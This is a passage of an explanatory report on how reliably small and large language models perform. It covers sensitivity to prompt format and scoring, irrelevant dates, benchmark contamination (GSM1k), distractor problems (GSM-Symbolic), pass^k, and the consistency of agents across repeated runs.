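On the two kinds of ordinary text, error scaled with parameter count to the power of about -0.05 on average, so a model with ten times as many parameters has an error only about 11% lower. On code, the exponent was about -0.3, so a tenfold increase in parameters roughly halves the error.

Their explanation is that a model goes off course when it produces a rare token it has hardly seen in training. Ordinary language has so many rare words and ideas that more data keeps adding new ones, whereas code has fewer. In their simplified mathematical model, the chance of producing such a token scales as m^(1/α - 1), where m is the amount of training data and α describes how quickly word frequencies fall off. For ordinary text α is close to 1, so the exponent is about zero, while for code α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about -0.33, near the measured value.

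Small base models are therefore almost as well calibrated as large ones in this sense. On text, s was about 0 for the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, and about -0.13 for the newer ones, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A tenfold increase in size made no difference in the older families and a 26% difference in the newer ones. If anything, a small gap has opened, though each family's estimate comes from only three to seven models.

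Instruction training lowers entropy, which helps assistants write long, coherent answers. It also raises log loss, because the model gives less probability to the many other ways a person might have written the same text. Cao and colleagues found that the largest instruction-trained models now have too little entropy, whereas the base models have too much.

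## Holding up when the question is reworded, altered or repeated

A benchmark score usually comes from asking a model each question once, in one wording, and the questions have often been online for years. Users phrase the same request in many ways, bring unpublished problems, and may need the same task done correctly every day. Researchers have to measure robustness to these changes separately from accuracy, because a model can be consistent while getting every version of a question wrong.

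### The same question in a different format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only details that shouldn't affect an answer. Their tool, FormatSpread, treats a prompt as a series of labelled fields, such as "Passage:" followed by a text and "Answer:" followed by a blank. It varies the capital letters, the punctuation after each label, the gaps between fields and the numbering of options. It then compares the formats:

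spread = accuracy with the best format - accuracy with the worst format

Testing every format on every question would take too much computation, so FormatSpread uses half its budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. As results come in, it concentrates on the most likely candidates.

Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each posed in ten random formats, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points for the Llama 2 and Falcon models. The largest gap was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. Larger models were also sensitive to format. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time.

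GPT-3.5, a commercial model that was already behind GPT-4, had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats. Searching more formats can only widen a spread, so GPT-3.5 was probably steadier than the small difference from 7.5 suggests. *ProSA* (2024) covers tasks with fixed answers and tasks where quality is a matter of judgement. But cost limited it to three versions of each prompt on two of its benchmarks, which is too few to find the worst case.

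### How much of the spread comes from scoring

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) argue that this accounts for much of the sensitivity to wording found in earlier studies. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates and scored the results in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. In the alternative, a second language model reads the written reply and decides whether it matches the correct answer.

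Under conventional scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a grade-school science test, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a language model judged the answers.

The next table gives all seven models' results on that test. The accuracy figures use GPT-4o mini as the judge, and the last two columns give the standard deviation across templates, in points, for each of two judges.

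| Model | Right (%) | GPT-4o mini as judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Ministral 8B | 83.5 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.3 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.7 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.2 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.9 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

With 12 templates, the spread is typically about three times the standard deviation, so the values in the third column imply spreads of roughly one to three and a half points. By this measure, Gemma 2 9B was as steady as the commercial models, and the other small models were nearly as steady. Gemini 2.0 Flash looked much less steady when it judged its own answers, so some of the remaining variation comes from the judge. The commercial models here are cheap ones, not the frontier models of their time.

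A better scoring program can also fix the problem without a judge. On the competition mathematics test MATH, where the conventional method recognises equivalent expressions, sensitivity was low with both methods.

A model's average score can stay stable across rewordings while its individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma 2 9B's answers to 50 questions from each of three tests, in all 12 templates. The model was always right or always wrong on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. On the other GPQA questions, whether it was right depended on the wording, though gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the average. One likely reason is that the model was guessing on many of these questions, so a change in wording could easily change its answer.

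The objection therefore explains most of the extreme spreads, but wording can still matter to a user with one hard question. The objection also matters less to programmers, because software that expects a single letter will fail if the model writes a correct sentence instead, even if a judge would accept that sentence.

### An irrelevant date in the prompt

Many chat systems add the current date to the system prompt, a set of instructions that users usually don't see. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine newer open-weight models multiple-choice questions with every date in 2024, changing nothing else. They checked that none of the questions depended on the date.

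The table shows the difference in accuracy, in points, between each model's best and worst dates. The first column averages three multiple-choice tests. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.88 | 9.85 | 7.32 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.22 | 8.33 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.11 | 6.06 | 2.44 |
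| Phi-4 | 1.75 | 3.03 | 1.83 |
| Single-GPU: Gemma 3 27B | 2.14 | 3.03 | 3.66 |
| Single-GPU: gpt-oss-20B | 3.46 | 12.88 | 7.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.22 | 7.58 | 5.49 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 1.85 | 4.55 | 1.83 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 4.03 | 14.42 | 6.71 |

Steadiness depends more on the developer than on model size. In the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the larger model was steadier on all three measures. But Phi-4, a small model, was at least as steady as every larger model in the table, and gpt-oss-120B was the least steady on two of the three measures.

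The only closed model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, ran with reasoning switched off on seven consecutive days in December 2025. Its GPQA accuracy varied by up to 4 points, while that of the four small models varied by 2.5 to 4.5 points over a full year of dates. A longer period gives more chances for an extreme result, so there is no sign that GPT-5.1 was steadier than the small models.

These figures are the extremes of 365 runs, so they exaggerate the difference between two ordinary days. Nearly all the GSM8K values are multiples of 0.76 points, which suggests a sample of about 132 problems. Llama 3.1 8B's 9.85 points would then be about 13 problems. The good and bad dates followed no pattern, and a date that helped one model was no more likely to help another.

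Changing the date also changed results on HumanEval, which runs the model's code against tests, so answer matching doesn't explain all of the variation. The effect was larger when models wrote out their reasoning. A different date can change an early word, which then changes the steps that follow.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also reworded the system prompt in six ways for Llama 3.1 8B. The standard deviation of its accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, was 0.78% of the average, the same as for the date. Hua and colleagues found slightly more variation, about one point, for the same model on a different test. Both results suggest that rewording has a modest effect on small models' average scores.

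### Fresh problems of the same kind

GSM8K has been online since 2021, so there is a particular risk that models' training data contains its questions. Such contamination also distorts time lags. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for it using GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written by people in the same style.

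The annotators, who worked for the data company Scale AI, could not use language models. They matched the number of steps in GSM8K's solutions, and a second group solved every problem independently. The researchers then removed problems until the answers were similar in size to those in GSM8K. Other annotators picked out the one new problem in a group of five 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new set is probably no harder.

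The next table compares results on the two sets. The last column repeats the comparison with a second prompt, whose worked examples don't come from GSM8K. Negative values mean the model did better on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop (points) | Drop with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 51.9 | 47.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
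| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | -2.2 | -0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | -1.2 |

Small models scored lower on the new problems than on the published GSM8K problems, while frontier models did not, so GSM8K scores understated the capability gap. Llama 3 8B trailed GPT-4o by 18 points on the published problems and by 24 on the new ones.

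The drops for individual models are less dependable because they change with the prompt. The second prompt reduces the average drop for the six small models from about 4 points to about 2, but increases the drop for a version of Phi-3 Mini built for longer texts from 1.1 to 3.5. The pattern across models is more convincing than any single model's result, especially since models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops.

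The frontier models may have avoided the drop because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve the new problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one of its models. The small models didn't rely only on memorising either, since Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems.

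### New numbers and irrelevant details

Writing 1,205 problems by hand cost about $180,000. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead generated problems by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filling in each template 50 different ways. The reasoning needed to solve each problem stayed the same.

Harder versions of the problems add information that changes the calculation. One problem is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. In a version with two more clauses, the rate drops to $0.30 after 25 minutes and bills over $10 get a 25% discount.

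Another version, called GSM-NoOp, adds a detail that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The table shows the percentage correct on the original 100 problems and the altered versions. The last column divides the score on problems with an added irrelevant detail by the original score, to separate robustness from accuracy.

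| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant detail | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 56 | 50.0 | 10.8 | 15.9 | 28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 | 25 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 | 21 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 89 | 82.5 | 53.1 | 29.4 | 33 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 | 25 |
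| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 | 26 |
| Single-GPU: Gemma 2 27B | 92 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 | 66 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 | 71 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 81 |

Gemma 2 9B trailed GPT-4o by 8 points on the original problems and by 41 when an irrelevant detail was added. It trailed by 46 when the problems had two more clauses, but those problems are also harder to solve.

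The effect of changing only names and numbers is much less certain. Gemma 2 9B's score fell by 8 points. Llama 3 8B's didn't fall, although it lost 6 points on GSM1k. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops statistically significant, but they acknowledge that the drops would not be significant under a test that Ivanova and colleagues proposed in 2025.

Gemma 2 9B's score varied by more than 12 points between the 50 sets of altered problems, but luck alone could explain that much variation. If a model had a fixed 79% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The standard deviation of Gemma's scores was 3 points.

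A 65-point drop after adding a useless detail is too large to be chance, but its size depends partly on how people read the problems. In one problem, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a pupil might reasonably assume that a teacher mentioned it for a reason. The kiwi problem is clearer. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the useless detail, generally did not help.

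The published results may also contain errors. The base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B have identical scores in nearly every column, as do several other pairs.

Successive small models got much better at the original problems but hardly any better at ignoring distractions. From Phi-2 to Phi-3.5 Mini, the score on the original problems rose by 35 points, but the share of that score kept when distractions were added rose only from 21% to 25%. For the instruction-trained Mistral 7B, that share rose from 24% in the first version to 28% in the third. OpenAI's models improved more, from 66% for GPT-4o to 81% for o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering.

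Given that last improvement, these results may not apply to current models. The small models in the study came out before small reasoning models such as Phi-4 Reasoning Plus and Qwen3, which similar training may also have helped. The evidence from OpenAI's smaller models is mixed. The reasoning model o1-mini kept a much larger share of its accuracy than GPT-4o mini, but only a slightly larger share than GPT-4o, and it was still misled by the kiwi problem.

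### Succeeding every time

Someone who automates a task needs it to work on every run. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds k times in a row, averaged over tasks:

pass^k = average of p^k

Here p is the model's chance of succeeding on a given task in one run. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, which is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

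A small difference in success rate between two models grows when they must succeed several times in a row. If runs are independent and all tasks are equally hard, a model that succeeds 98% of the time succeeds eight times in a row 85% of the time. A model that succeeds 90% of the time does so only 43% of the time, so the gap grows from 8 points to 42. If the two models improved to 99.5% and 97%, the gap would shrink to 2.5 points in one run but would still be almost 18 over eight.

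Tasks are rarely equally hard, however. A model can reach 90% accuracy by always succeeding on nine tasks out of ten and always failing the tenth. Its pass^8 is then also 90%, more than twice what it would be if the model had a 90% chance of success on every task. Researchers therefore can't calculate pass^k from an accuracy score and have to run each task several times.

The simpler calculation does work for different problems drawn at random. Using the scores above for problems with new names and numbers, Gemma 2 9B would get five problems in a row right about 31% of the time and GPT-4o about 77%. The gap grows from 16 points on one problem to 46 points over five.

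### Agents that repeat the same task

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, five times on each task. The models range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

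The evaluation used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but an earlier review found errors in 24 of them.

The study separates reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changes, predictability and safety. To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed how tools named and formatted their data. They divided accuracy under each change by normal accuracy, capping the result at 1. This is the same idea as the share of accuracy kept in the maths test.

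Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy over two years of releases. The overall reliability score, which excludes safety, improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA. Even recent frontier models often failed on repeat runs of tasks they had already solved. They tended to take the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order.

The overall score may have risen slowly partly because most models were already close to the maximum for tool failures and changed data formats, which together make up two ninths of it. This doesn't apply to consistency, which was low throughout.

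Rewording the instructions affected some models much more than others, although the latest frontier models improved modestly. This need not conflict with the small effects that Hua and colleagues found, because an agent takes many steps and a slightly different first step can change the outcome. Similarly, the date had more influence when models wrote out their reasoning.

In a study by Rabanser and colleagues, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but robustness generally improved with size. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. The smaller models in the study are commercial ones of undisclosed size, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study has no open-weight models, so it can't show how often a 9-billion-parameter model on a laptop would succeed five times in a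 row.

### High consistency from repeated failure

There is a simpler possible reason for the smaller models' high consistency. The study calculates whether a model's runs end the same way as

outcome consistency = average of (2p - 1)²

where p is now the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A task gets 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do. It also gets 1 if all five fail. A model that can't do most of the tasks therefore gets a high score.

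Two invented models show how misleading this can be. The weak one has a 50% chance of success on a tenth of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The strong one has a 90% chance on four fifths of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The table gives the values expected over many runs.

| Measure | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 5 | 72 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.90 | 0.71 |
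| Succeeds five times in a row, pass^5 (%) | 0.3 | 47 |
| pass^5 divided by pass@5 (%) | 3 | 59 |

The weak model is more consistent only because it nearly always fails. The last row excludes tasks that the model fails on all five attempts and gives the share of the remaining tasks that it solves every time. The same measure for small and large models would show whether the small ones are more consistent on tasks they can do or just fail more predictably.

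### Repeatability on a laptop

Rabanser and colleagues set the models to choose the most likely next token wherever the developer allowed it. In principle, this should give the same reply every time, but the runs still differed. The number of requests a server handles together can change tiny rounding errors in the calculations, and those errors occasionally change a word in the reply.

A small model on a user's own computer can avoid this variation, giving exactly the same reply to the same prompt if the weights, software, hardware and settings stay the same. Changing any of these can bring the variation back. For Llama 3.1 8B, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that changing the number of questions processed together, the numerical precision or the graphics card each moved accuracy by around half a percent of its average. Commercial services can also be consistent. GPT-5.1 got identical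 scores whenever the researchers repeated a test with the same date.

Exact repeatability makes faults easier to reproduce and fix, but it doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. A local model that wrongly subtracts the five small kiwis will do so every time. The user would have to reword the problem or allow some randomness in the replies to find out that the answer was in doubt.
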